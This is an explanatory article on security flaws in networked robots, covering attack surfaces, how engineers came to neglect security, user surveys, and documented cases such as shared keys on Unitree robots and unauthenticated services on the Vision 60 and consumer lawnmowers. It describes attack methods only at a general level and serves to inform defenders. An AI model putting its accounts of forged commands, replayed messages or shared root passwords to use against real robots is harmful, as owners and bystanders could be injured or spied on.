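# Security weaknesses in robots and AI systems: a neglected engineering problem, seen from 2016

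## What is a networked robot, and what does hacking one mean?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. Industrial robots are mostly jointed arms that weld, cut or lift things in factories. Service robots include vacuum cleaners, warehouse carts and surgical machines. A networked robot also exchanges data with other computers, over a cable, a radio link or the internet, and that connection lets people hack it from a distance. Hacking a robot means making it do something its owner has not allowed. An arm may move where it should not, a camera may send pictures to a stranger, or the machine may stop.

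Between about 2009 and 2017, researchers showed that they could do this to home robots, a surgical robot, factory arms, drones and cars. They rarely used exotic techniques. In *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity*, Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021) note that robots typically lacked protections that ordinary computing had used for some thirty years, such as firewalls and encrypted communication, so even attackers without much skill could succeed.

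### How a command becomes a movement

Industrial robots from different makers have largely the same design. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) studied a typical one, a six-axis arm made by ABB that can carry 6 kg. It cost about $75,000, including its cage, cabling and installation.

Suppose an operator wants to turn the robot's first joint 30 degrees to the left. She pushes the joystick on a teach pendant, a heavy-duty tablet with buttons. (In routine production, the robot runs a stored program instead.) The command goes to the robot controller, a cabinet of computers that turns commands into motor movements. Inside, a main computer interprets the command and plans the arm's path, and a second computer, the axis computer, drives the motors of the individual joints. Sensors measure each motor's actual position, and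 the axis computer compares it with the intended position and corrects the drive signal, a process engineers call a closed loop. When someone presses the emergency stop (E-stop), a separate board, made mostly of relays and simple circuits, blocks the motors to halt the robot at once.

The operator of a teleoperated robot may be very far from its motors. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) worked with the Raven II, a two-armed surgical robot built for research. A network carries the surgeon's hand movements from a console to the robot, and video and touch feedback back to her. A single PC at the robot runs the control loop a thousand times a second. In one field trial, the robot was in the Mojave desert and a drone carried the last wireless hop of the connection. An attacker who changes the commands makes the arm move wrongly, and one who changes the video can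 lead the surgeon to unknowingly give a harmful command.

Even a robot with no outside connection has a network inside it. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens et al., 2018) describes a robot as a "network of computers", in which sensors, motors, power units and user interfaces exchange messages. According to *Robot hazards* (2018), manufacturers typically put some encryption and password checks on the user-facing network, but often none on the internal one. Someone who gets past the outer network therefore often meets little further resistance.

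### Where an outsider can get in

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can send it input. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets the attacker use one of those points to do something the system should not allow. A robot's attack surface includes the whole path a command takes.

The first way to reach a robot is through the local network. A factory connects its controllers to office computers so that staff can load programs and watch production, and an attacker who has broken into one of those computers can then try to break into the robots. Some robots can also be reached directly from the internet. Quarta and colleagues spent about two weeks querying two public indexes of internet-connected devices and found 28 robots with a reachable file-transfer service, including an ABB controller that anyone could access because its login was switched off. Twenty-eight is a small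 number, but the search covered only the largest manufacturers and one type of service. A later scan, *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018), found research robots that strangers could control from the public internet.

A less visible connection is the "service box", a router that some manufacturers fit so their technicians can monitor the robot remotely, over the internet or a mobile data connection. If it is carelessly configured, every factory that uses the same manufacturer's robots shares one mobile network and can reach all the others. Quarta and colleagues examined a router from a widely used supplier and found a flaw that let them read its settings without a valid login. A simple search found 1,044 of that supplier's devices online.

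Operators usually control smaller robots by radio. Sabouri (2026) describes in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* how operators steer Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, from a tablet over Wi-Fi. During the initial set-up, the owner's phone often uses Bluetooth to send the robot the name and password of the home or office Wi-Fi. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that an attacker could exploit this step on the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. By hiding a command in malformed Wi-Fi details, the attacker could gain root access, which is complete control of the robot's operating system. Encryption did not prevent this because every unit shipped with the same key.

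The same robot sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. Connections like this make the manufacturer's cloud servers part of the attack surface. Sabouri reports that a Unitree service named CloudSail kept robots permanently connected to the company's servers. An intruder who took over such a service might reach many customers' robots at once. Cerrudo and Apa (2017), in *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, count phone apps, cloud services and firmware (a device's built-in software) as parts of a robot "ecosystem". They found flaws in products from several manufacturers without having all the physical robots, because they could examine the apps and firmware separately.

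Finally, some robots have exposed physical ports, including three well-known commercial models listed by Mayoral Vilches and colleagues: Baxter, the UR3 and Pepper. They report that in some cases, plugging in a USB device was enough to cause critical damage.

### Attackers on the network and attackers in the room

How much an attacker can do depends partly on where he is. A network attacker sends data from somewhere else, perhaps another country, while a physical attacker can touch the machine. The simplest example of a physical attacker in the analysis by Quarta and colleagues is the robot's own operator, who holds the pendant every day. Another is a dishonest contractor who plugs a laptop into the controller's open Ethernet port. They assume the contractor can do everything a network attacker can and also reach internal connections. The ABB controller's cabinet had a lock, but it was only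 there to protect people from electric shocks, and a screwdriver was enough to get past it.

Physical access is harder to get, though, and the attacker risks being seen. Bonaci and colleagues set it aside for remote surgery because somebody will probably be watching both the console and the robot. That is reasonable for an operating theatre but less convincing for a machine that drives itself around a warehouse or a shopping centre, which is why Zhu and colleagues consider exposed ports a particular problem on mobile robots. Physical and remote access also overlap. An employee may carry an infected USB stick into the factory for an attacker who never comes near it, and a Bluetooth attacker has to be nearby but need not touch anything.

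### Protecting a command on its way

The operator's command to turn joint one by 30 degrees is a small packet of data. Several separate things can go wrong with it, and each needs its own protection.

Authentication checks that a packet really comes from the operator's pendant or console. Without it, the controller will carry out the command in any correctly formatted packet, whoever sent it. Authorization determines what a known user may do, so that a person with permission to start a program cannot also replace the robot's software. Integrity means that nobody has altered the packet on the way, for example by changing an angle from 30 degrees to 90. Encryption scrambles the packet so that only holders of a key can read it, which matters most for camera images and passwords.

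Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from reusing a message. An attacker who cannot read an encrypted "close the gripper" message may still be able to record it and send it again an hour later, when closing the gripper does harm. To prevent this, engineers number the messages and add an integrity check that covers the number, so the controller can reject old ones. Standard tools combine these protections. Bonaci and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to protect surgical robot traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that also secures web pages.

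The glossary entry *man-in-the-middle attack (MitM)*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes an attack in which the attacker sits between two communicating parties to intercept or alter their data. If one of the parties is a robot, the operator's commands pass through the attacker's computer first, and the attacker can forward them unchanged, delay them, drop some or rewrite them. Bonaci and colleagues distinguish this from the weaker position of a network observer, who listens to the traffic and inserts false messages while the surgeon and the robot still communicate directly.

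A denial of service attack stops a system from doing its work. The attacker may flood the controller with traffic or jam its radio link. On the Raven II, an attacker could do it with a single packet that triggered the robot's own emergency stop. Authentication would help against a forged packet, but cryptography cannot stop radio jamming. Interruptions can also do more harm to a robot than to an office computer. A four-legged robot has to balance actively all the time, and Sabouri says a delay of just 50 milliseconds can make one miss its footing on stairs.

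### False input without a break-in

An attacker can also give a robot false sensor input without interfering with its computers or the messages between them. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (Shah, 2019) gives the example of jamming a self-driving vehicle's optical sensors so that it makes an emergency stop. Similarly, someone could alter an object so that the machine-learning model processing the camera's images misidentifies it. Passwords and encryption don't prevent these attacks, because the software runs as its makers intended and the false information comes in through the sensors.

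An attacker can therefore subvert a robot in two ways, by breaking into its computers or by feeding its sensors and models false input, and can combine the two. For example, someone who has broken into the controller can alter its stored calibration data so that the controller misreads working sensors.

### Why a safe machine can be insecure

Safety, in engineering, is the protection of people and property against accidents and faults. Security is protection against people who deliberately try to misuse a system. Menon and Vidalis, who study conflicts between the two fields, point out that each has its own methods for assessing threats and its own criteria for accepting a risk. Another way to put the distinction, which *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) takes from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, is that safety concerns harm that the system does to its environment and security concerns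 harm that the environment does to the system. (The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, which is why the paper proposes separate terms.)

The MiR-100, a mobile robot that carries loads around factories, shows that a robot designed to prevent accidents can still be open to attack. It had safety-rated laser scanners, wired to a small industrial computer that cut the power to the motors when anything came too close. That is a sound design for protecting an inattentive worker. But the robot also ran its own Wi-Fi hotspot with a default password, and nothing separated the hotspot from the internal network. The safety computer also still had its default password. Zhu and colleagues describe how an attacker could connect over Wi-Fi, download the safety program, change it to ignore the scanners and load it back. The robot would then still detect a person in its path but would not stop. The attacker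 could disable the emergency stop in the same way. The manufacturer acknowledged the flaw and has since fixed it.

Safety features can also give attackers a way in. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* mentions emergency maintenance passwords and remote diagnostic connections. Engineers add these to deal with faults quickly, but an attacker may be able to use them just as easily.

### What had changed by about 2016

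For decades these weaknesses mattered little, because few outsiders could get near an industrial robot or its network. Matellán, Rodríguez-Lera and Balsa, of the University of León, wrote in 2016 that walls had protected such robots from intruders and isolation had protected them from hackers, but that neither was reliable any longer. They compared this to what happened to ordinary computers when the internet began to spread. Factories were connecting their robots to save money and raise output. One large car plant had linked all 259 of its robots to central control and monitoring systems.

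Robots were also moving into homes. The International Federation of Robotics counted 3.7 million household robots sold in 2015, 11% more than the year before, and its *31 million robots helping in households worldwide by 2019* (2016) forecast sales of about 31 million more from 2016 to 2019. Nearly all of these were floor cleaners, and many had no network connection, so the totals overstate how many hackable robots people owned, but they do show how quickly households were getting used to robots.

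Factories were starting to remove the cages around robots. They had traditionally kept workers safe by shutting them out of the area while a robot was running, according to BSI's *Robots and robotic devices*. A collaborative robot, or cobot, works near people without a cage, and in February 2016 the standards body ISO (2016) published safety requirements for cobots in a specification called ISO/TS 15066. Manufacturers were also moving safety functions from fixed wiring into software. Quarta and colleagues found that the switch between manual and automatic mode on ABB's YuMi cobot was a control on the pendant's screen. An attacker could change the mode without the operator noticing and move the arms at full speed while she stood beside them.

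## Why did robot engineers neglect security?

On 31 March 2016, a group of British and American roboticists met near the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Robotics in the UK & US (Robot RUKUS)*. A reporter from Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos, went to ask whether the robots they were building were secure against hackers. In the resulting article, *Before robots can take over they need better security against hackers*, three roboticists explain why their field had paid so little attention to security. The news aggregator Cyware (2016) lists the article under 1 April.

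David Lane, a professor of autonomous systems engineering at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, said that the technology for protecting robots was readily available. But companies, he said, were concentrating so hard on sensing, planning and the robot itself that they "haven't really been thinking very hard about the cybersecurity side". He also saw some tension between security and ease of use, because protection can make a system awkward to operate. He thought companies would need to bring in security people to persuade roboticists to accept it.

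Justin Manley, a consultant who worked mainly on undersea robots, thought the failures were cultural rather than technological. For decades engineers could not communicate with a robot under water, so they had no reason to worry that someone else might. By 2016 undersea robots were exchanging messages with each other, and their designers had to start considering whether those messages could be trusted. Technologists have also tended to treat security as an afterthought, according to a remark the reporter credits to Lane, though it appears in the middle of the passage on Manley and may be his.

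A reporter asked Kaspar Althoefer, a robotic surgery researcher at King's College London, about the experiments by Bonaci and colleagues on the Raven II. Althoefer answered that his own work was for operating theatres "isolated from the outside world", and that he would probably leave security to an expert.

Three men at an event promoting their industry are not a representative sample of the profession, but their reasons can be checked against how engineers built robots and how customers bought and used them.

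### The assumption of isolation

Manley's explanation also fits factory robots, which worked for decades behind walls and off the network. *Cryptobotics* (Morante, Victores and Balaguer, 2015), an opinion article by three roboticists in Madrid, says that roboticists made a similar assumption about people, taking it for granted that anyone who knew enough to interfere with a robot would mean well. It compares this "happy naivety" to that of computing in its early days. The article accepts that the assumption may once have been true, but says that robots in homes and public places raised problems the field had not had to face in its previous 60 years.

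If isolation was the real reason engineers neglected security, we would expect them to have protected the robots that were never isolated, and some did. Matellán and colleagues wrote that manufacturers hardened defence and security robots first, because such machines face hostile attacks by definition. Morante and colleagues give a commercial example, the BeamPro, a telepresence robot that lets a remote user move around a building and talk to the people there. It used secure protocols, encrypted its traffic and authenticated its data. Its designers could hardly have assumed that it would be offline, because it is useless without a network.

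The military example is weaker than it looks, though. Morante and colleagues also cite a 2012 news report that only 30% to 50% of America's Predator and Reaper drones were using fully encrypted transmissions, even though everyone involved must have known that the aircraft had enemies.

Isolation also doesn't explain why robots were not protected when they were connected to networks. Robot makers added many of the connections themselves. Quarta and colleagues note that ABB gave its controllers a web interface that let outside programs communicate with the robot, and that other developers then built ways to control industrial robots from a smartphone. Universities put robots online too. The University of South Alabama's *The Serious Security Problem Looming Over Robotics* describes how researchers at Brown University scanned the internet for laboratory robots and, with the owners' permission,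 took control of one called Herb2 at the University of Washington. They could look through its camera, see where its arms were and make it speak.

### Training and the division of labour

Althoefer's answer fairly described how specialists divide up their work, but it depends on a security expert being there. A small robotics company or university group may not have one. Even a laboratory with the technical skill to run a robot like Herb2 may well have nobody whose job is security.

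ROS (Robot Operating System), open-source software that the programs of many robots use to exchange messages, came out of such an environment. *SROS2* (2022), a paper on security tools for its successor, ROS 2, explains that the original developers wanted to give researchers the software they needed for new work in robotics and did not design ROS with security in mind. Security got more attention once companies put ROS into products and governments used it in their programmes. Mayoral-Vilches, who worked on ROS 2 from 2014, came to security only in 2018, after about five years of building robots. His doctoral thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), still calls robot security a nascent field that needs more tools and training material for engineers.

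But engineers can do a good deal of security work without special training. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) draws on interviews with 26 industry experts about software in general. It concludes that developers lack knowledge of detailed security concepts but still manage to build security features that work in practice. If that was also true of robot developers ten years earlier, many could have added a login or an encrypted connection had anyone asked for one.

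The history of YARP (Yet Another Robot Platform), an alternative to ROS, suggests that engineers could know the risks and still choose ease of use over security, the tension that Lane described. The developers warned users in the documentation that they could expect a robot on the open internet to "make a crude gesture at your funders" one day, on the orders of some amateur hacker in New Zealand. They had even written an authentication check, and by 2015 every copy of YARP included it. However, the software skipped the check unless the user supplied a file with a key, because the developers wanted to stay compatible with existing systems.

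### What the market rewarded

Companies also had an economic reason to leave security for later. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore (2006) argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. Customers generally reward vendors for adding features and being first to market. Security requires long testing and works best in simple products, so it conflicts with both goals. Anderson and Moore conclude that in many markets it is rational for a vendor to release a product early and leave the repairs for version 3.

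Makers of cheap household robots were under the same pressure as software companies. Researchers at the University of Washington found easily exploitable flaws in three such robots, the RoboSapien V2, the Rovio and the Spykee. A writer for IEEE Spectrum called their lack of security features understandable, since a robot's success depended so much on its cost.

Anderson and Moore also explain why vendors neglect security in platforms, meaning products that other people write software for. While a vendor is trying to establish a platform, it has to please those outside developers, and security makes their work harder, so vendors commonly ignore it at first. Once they dominate the market, they add too much of it to lock customers in. The early neglect fits ROS and YARP quite well, because both became more useful with every program that outsiders contributed. But ROS is free and open source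 and has no customers to lock in, so the later stage does not apply to it.

It is less obvious why customers did not insist on secure robots. Anderson and Moore answer with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so a buyer might offer the average, $1,500. At that price no owner of a good car will sell, so only lemons remain, and the price drops to about $1,000. Software buyers likewise cannot check a vendor's claims about security, so they will not pay extra for it, and the vendor has little reason to invest in it. Often the vendor does not know how secure the product is either.

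A robot buyer can measure an arm's reach, speed and accuracy, but cannot tell from a data sheet whether the controller checks passwords properly. So a manufacturer that spent another year on security would have had to charge more for a robot that looked no better than its competitors'.

Security also depends on who bears the losses when it fails. Anderson and Moore compare British and American banks. American banks were generally liable for card fraud unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually avoid liability by insisting that their cash machines were secure. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Their staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became careless. The makers of home robots resembled the British banks in one respect, since the owner, not the maker, suffers when a stranger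 looks through the camera.

Factories are a harder case for this theory, because the company that buys the robot bears much of the damage itself. Quarta and colleagues quote an executive of the robot maker FANUC, who said that unplanned downtime can cost as much as $20,000 in potential profit a minute. Customers with that much to lose ought to demand secure robots. If they do not, they most likely do not know about the risk or do not believe in it.

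### What robot users told the Milan researchers

Quarta and colleagues, mostly at the Politecnico di Milano, surveyed users about this as background to their laboratory attack on an ABB robot. They sent a questionnaire to 50 experts, including robotics researchers, engineers who worked with the large manufacturers and people from companies that depend on industrial robots. Twenty replied, though some skipped questions.

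| What respondents reported | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They did not enforce access control on the robot | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| Their robot controllers were accessible from the internet | 5 of 18 | 28% (rounded to 30% in the paper) |
| Nobody had ever audited their computer infrastructure | 13 of 17 | 76% |
| Nobody had ever audited the network that controls the robots | 15 of 17 | 88% |
| They did not consider cyber attacks on robots a realistic threat | 9 of 17 | 53% |

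These users cared about safety. Eleven of 18 had customised the safety measures on their robots, some by adding sensors that track people. Yet only two of 17 knew of any audit of the network that controls how those robots move.

The numbers are too small to support a claim about the industry, as Quarta and colleagues acknowledge. Five out of 18 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 10% to 50% even if the respondents were a random sample, and they were not. Of the 50 experts, 30 never replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in security or unusually relaxed about it. Eleven came from universities, six from industry and two had experience of both. Only eight gave a number of robots in production, so the answers describe research laboratories at least as much as factories.

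The survey does establish that lax practice existed among people who knew robots well. There is also a hint that disbelief in attacks was more common among industry developers. Of the eight respondents who thought an attack realistic, just one was a developer working in industry, and one more had experience both inside and outside industry. When the researchers asked what an attack would cost, six of the ten who answered said that it could not be quantified. It is difficult to get a budget for preventing a loss that nobody can estimate, and Anderson and Moore make the same complaint about information security as a whole.

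### Safety work that left attackers out

Robot makers had long experience of preventing injuries. Mayoral-Vilches dates the first human death attributed to a robot to 1979, and says it led agencies and companies to develop safety standards. No comparable event had forced robot makers to think about security. Quarta and colleagues looked at the standards for industrial robots and found rules on matters such as stopping functions and speed limits, but no explicit instruction to consider attackers when assessing risks. By then, standards bodies had done more to address attacks on cars and industrial control systems.

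An engineer could therefore follow every rule, carry out a careful risk assessment and never ask what would happen if somebody wanted the robot to do harm. The login system on ABB's controller, for example, kept all users' passwords in a file scrambled with a key that was stored at the beginning of the same file. When the Milan researchers reported this, ABB said it was by design, because the login was more for safety than for security. It gave users different roles and kept them from making mistakes. That answer is sensible if the only person to worry about is a careless technician, but an attacker can read the key and unscramble the file.

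ABB neglected security because it had considered who should be allowed to do what only as a way to prevent accidents. Ignorance and cost-cutting do not explain the neglect, because ABB was a large, experienced company selling expensive machines.

### Real-time limits

Engineers also had technical reasons for caution. A robot's control software has to finish each round of calculation before a fixed deadline, and encryption uses computing time. Morante and colleagues raise this objection, but point out that when Google moved Gmail to encrypted connections, encryption took less than 1% of processor load on its front-end machines and required no extra hardware. Based on their own work with humanoid robots, they would accept a 1% overhead as long as the timing remained predictable. They leave open whether a slow 8 MHz microcontroller could encrypt in real time, and whether authentication is practical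 on the time-critical links between a robot's parts.

Gmail is not a very good comparison, because a delay of a few milliseconds goes unnoticed in a mail server but not in a motor controller. The delay that security adds has to be measured on actual robots, as Bonaci and colleagues did with the Raven II.

Many of the missing protections would not have slowed a robot down. Quarta and colleagues found textbook programming errors in ABB's controller, of a kind that automatic tools can find in source code before a product ships. They took this as a sign that ABB had not done even basic checks. Such tools run on the programmer's computer, so they don't affect whether the robot meets its deadlines.

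ABB's controller ran on VxWorks, an operating system for machines with strict timing. Since 2004, VxWorks had offered another protection. On suitable processors, it could keep ordinary programs apart from the core of the system, so that a flaw in one program would not expose the whole system. More than twelve years later, even the newer versions of ABB's robot software did not use this. Separation involves a trade-off with real-time performance, which may have been ABB's reason. But Quarta and colleagues also observe that research on such operating systems had concentrated on predictable timing, efficiency and safety, and much less on security.

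### Old machines that owners hesitate to patch

Industrial robots last far longer than office computers. Quarta and colleagues found second-hand ABB arms of the model they studied on sale for $13,000 to $28,950, with a controller from an outdated generation. Because robots last so long, manufacturers have many old models to support, and some flaws become "forever-day" vulnerabilities, which are widely known but never fixed.

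Even when a fix exists, a factory owner may not install it. Installing it means stopping the robot, which by FANUC's figure can cost up to $20,000 a minute. The update may also introduce a bug into a production line that was working well. So the cost of downtime, which should make owners want secure robots, also makes them reluctant to patch the ones they have.

The patching problem is usually said to make attacks worse by giving attackers more time, but it also helps to explain the neglect. A manufacturer has less reason to write fixes quickly if customers are slow to install them, and old design decisions persist because customers' programs depend on them. ABB, for example, planned to keep supporting its tools for writing programs on the teach pendant, even though they relied on Microsoft software that Microsoft had stopped supporting. Shipping early and getting it right by version 3 may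 be rational for a software company whose customers will install version 3, but a factory may still be running version 1 fifteen years later.

### Was the neglect reasonable?

There is a respectable argument that engineers were right to spend their time on other things. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko made it for computing in general in an interview with Communications of the ACM. He said that standard measures, which experts had recommended for decades, could have prevented most damaging attacks, but organisations had not taken them because "cybersecurity has simply not been very important". Businesses mostly deal with ordinary crime and mistakes, and they gradually spend more on protection as crime moves online. In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Schneier recommends Odlyzko's essay on the subject and reprints its abstract, which adds that the world has so far avoided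 the giant digital catastrophes that people keep predicting.

The evidence from robots seems to support him. When Mayoral-Vilches surveyed ROS users in 2019, only 9% had ever seen an attack. *Poor robot security could lead to 'Skynet' nightmare, warn researchers*, an article on Sophos's news site Naked Security, similarly suggests that fears about the flaws Cerrudo and Apa reported in 2017 "could be overstated". A company that spent a large part of its budget protecting caged, unconnected robots in 1995 would have wasted most of the money.

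By 2016 the argument had become weaker because related machines were already under attack. Quarta and colleagues cite a 2014 incident at a German steel mill that left operators unable to shut down a blast furnace. They also cite 295 incidents reported to the US agency for industrial control systems in 2015, of which 22 reached the core of critical systems. A low count of robot incidents is also weaker evidence if hardly anyone is looking for them, and 15 of the 17 users in the Milan survey had never had the robot network audited.

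Odlyzko's reasoning also depends on being able to adapt as threats appear. An office that replaces its laptops every few years can do this, but a robot maker has to anticipate what attackers will do over the machine's whole working life, and can correct mistakes only slowly. Odlyzko still thinks ordinary businesses should concentrate on basic precautions, including firewalls, two-factor authentication and security training. At most, his argument justifies not building elaborate defences against a foreign intelligence service, but it does not excuse basic mistakes such as leaving the key in the same file as the passwords.

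### Did attitudes change?

Disbelief seems to have faded within a few years. At a European conference for industrial users of ROS in December 2020, Mayoral-Vilches found that 93% of 28 respondents thought their robots could be hacked. This is only roughly comparable with the Milan survey. It is easier to agree that a robot can be hacked than that an attack is realistic, and people who answer a security poll probably already care about security.

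In Mayoral-Vilches's 2019 survey of ROS users, which drew 52 responses, 73% said they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, and the same share said their organisations were open to investing. Only 26% had done so. Most of the measures they had taken were firewalls and other barriers around the network, and just 36% used defences made specifically for robots. Mayoral-Vilches reads the gap between willingness and spending as a sign that investment would grow. He has a professional interest in that growth, since the robot security company Alias Robotics partly funded his research. The gap could equally mean that organisations knew about the risk but budgets and deadlines mattered more.

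A much larger survey supports the second reading. QNX's *Inside the Robot* (2026) surveyed 1,000 developers and engineers working on commercial robots in seven countries. Of these, 84% agreed that pressure to deliver on time and within budget can lead developers to compromise on critical aspects such as safety. The figure was 92% in the United States and 73% in Japan. The question did not mention security, and respondents agreed only that such compromises can happen, not that they had made them. Still, safety has had binding rules and dedicated engineers for decades, so it would be surprising if security fared better under the same deadlines.

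The same developers did put security first when asked what mattered in choosing a new operating system: 47% named it, ahead of real-time performance at 34% and cost at 26%. QNX, which sells operating systems that it advertises as secure, had reason to welcome that result. Robot buyers now express similar views. ABB reported that 95% of respondents in a survey of the car industry rated cybersecurity as significant, and 53% as extremely significant. According to All About Industries (2025), the respondents were 473 decision-makers at vehicle manufacturers and their suppliers. Their answers differ sharply from those of the nine Milan respondents who saw no realistic threat. But buyers who want security must also be able to recognise it, and neither survey tested whether these buyers could.

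## What kinds of security flaw do robots have?

Most security flaws in robots occur because the software fails to check something, such as who sent a command, whether an update came from the manufacturer, or whether incoming data fits in the memory reserved for it.

Most of the cases here come from two surveys, nine years apart. In the earlier one, in 2017, Cerrudo and Apa of the security company IOActive examined products from six companies. SoftBank, UBTECH and Robotis made humanoids, Universal Robots and Rethink Robotics made industrial robots, and Asratec made control software that other companies built into their robots. Working mainly from apps, firmware and other software, Cerrudo and Apa found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in what they called a high-level look rather than a deep audit. They published the types of flaw without saying which robot had which, to give the makers time to fix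 them.

In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, mostly from Alias Robotics, reported on three consumer robots: the Hookii Neomow lawnmower, the Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, and the HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner. They used CAI, an AI agent that Alias Robotics developed, and found 9 vulnerabilities in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. Apa is a co-author, so the two surveys are not fully independent.

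IOActive and Alias Robotics both sell security services, so they benefit when robots look insecure. This is little reason to doubt a specific flaw that others can reproduce, but it is a reason to be careful with their general claims. For example, Cerrudo and Apa conclude that robot security had worsened since a 2009 University of Washington study, in which Denning and colleagues found that household robots did not protect their users' security and privacy. But Denning's group looked at three robots and IOActive looked at quite different products, with no common measure, so the comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that the problem had not gone away.

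The table sorts the flaws by the missing check. The early cases are from IOActive's 2017 survey, except for the ABB controller.

| Flaw | What the software fails to do | What an attacker gains | Case from 2009–2017 | Case from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authentication | Check who is sending a command | Use of the robot's functions | Robot services with no username or password | Vision 60 robot dog |
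| Unencrypted link | Keep outsiders from reading messages | Passwords, video, location; often a way to forge commands | Apps that sent critical data in readable form | Hookii lawnmower |
| Default or shared password or key | Give each robot its own secret | Access to every robot of that model | Default passwords that owners could not change | Yarbo lawnmower |
| Unsigned update | Check that new software comes from the maker | Lasting control of the robot | Robots that let outsiders replace their software | HOBOT window cleaner |
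| Memory error | Check that data fits the space reserved for it | A crash, or the chance to run the attacker's own code | ABB factory controller | Unitree G1 humanoid |
| Weak cloud permissions | Check which robots a user or device may access | Other people's robots | None in the survey | Shark vacuums |
| Leak of private data | Ask the owner's consent, or check who is requesting the data | Maps, images, habits, contact details | Apps that sent out the user's GPS location | Hookii lawnmower |

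### Missing authentication

Cerrudo and Apa considered missing authentication one of their most critical findings. Most of the robots had services that a phone or another computer could use remotely, and some important services required no username or password. Cerrudo and Apa could sometimes bypass the logins that did exist. They blamed this partly on companies, which often sold research prototypes without adding any protection.

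Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, reported this flaw in two successive years in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics used by armed forces and security teams. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reported that anyone who plugged a device into one of the network sockets on the robot's body could join its internal network without a password. An attacker could also attach a Wi-Fi access point there and reconnect later over Wi-Fi. Nine months later, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described a flaw in a newer version of the control app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch through the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop. Neither advisory reported a fix.

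All three consumer robots in the March 2026 study accepted connections without checking who was making them. The lawnmower had a debugging service that gave root access to anyone on the local network. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner accepted Bluetooth connections from any device in range. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues confirmed that 16 commands on the window cleaner, including motor control and a factory reset, worked without a login.

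Universal Robots, one of the companies in the 2017 survey, had a new flaw of this type in 2026. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes how an attacker could run commands on its cobots' operating system without logging in. The attack worked only if the robot's owner had switched on a particular network service and the attacker could reach it. Universal Robots has released a fix, which factories need to install.

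### Unencrypted links

In 2017, most of the robots that Cerrudo and Apa evaluated had poorly protected connections to apps and other software, and sent critical information unencrypted or with weak encryption. Nine years later, the Hookii lawnmower was sending its GPS position to the company's server unencrypted every 30 seconds. Its software had a setting for TLS encryption, but it was turned off. Real-time limits can't explain that choice, since the mower's motor control doesn't depend on a position report sent twice a minute.

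If a link also lacks authentication, an attacker can forge commands as well as read them. On the 2025 version of the Vision 60, an attacker could record the traffic between the operator's tablet and the robot, imitate it and send any valid command from his own computer. The robot could communicate over Wi-Fi or a mobile phone network. INCIBE rated the flaw's severity 9.2 out of 10 and noted that the commands were based on a widely documented protocol, which made an attack more likely. On the 2026 version, somebody on the local network could use a man-in-the-middle attack to disconnect the operator and keep her from regaining control.

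The window-cleaning robot's commands each carried a check value, but it was a single byte that anyone could calculate. The robot also accepted the same command more than once, so an attacker could record one and replay it.

### Default and shared passwords and keys

Manufacturers find it convenient to put the same password or key in every robot, but anyone who extracts it from one robot can use it on all the others. Cerrudo and Apa found default passwords that were hard or impossible for owners to change.

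The Yarbo, a modular yard robot that costs about $5,000 and weighs over 200 pounds, is a recent case. The German researcher Andreas Makris, one of the people behind the 2025 attack on the Unitree G1, found that every unit had the same root password. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* explains that an owner could change it, but the next software update would change it back. Makris estimated that the flaws affected more than 11,000 robots, about 5,400 of them in the United States and Europe, according to the Russian security magazine Хакер's *Исследователь нашел бэкдор и множество уязвимостей в газонокосилках-роботах* (2026). Reporters from The Verge visited several owners and confirmed that the addresses and Wi-Fi details Makris had obtained were correct.

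Hookii's lawnmowers all shared one set of login details for the company's message server, and the server still had its factory-set administrator password. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used these credentials to see 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

In 2025, every Unitree G1 shared the same key, which also worked on several other models. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) lists the fixed keys among the main flaws, along with a login step that checked only for one fixed word. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the public record of a related flaw, explains that the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids shared firmware. The researchers warned in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* that an infected robot could therefore search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth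 range and take them over.

### Unsigned updates

Firmware controls what a robot does, so an attacker who replaces it may keep control of the robot long after the initial break-in. Code signing is meant to prevent this. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the robot installs only updates with a valid signature.

In 2017, most of the robots Cerrudo and Apa examined did not sufficiently restrict who could install apps or update the operating system. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), a look back at that work, adds that some of the updates were unsigned. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner still had unsigned updates in 2026.

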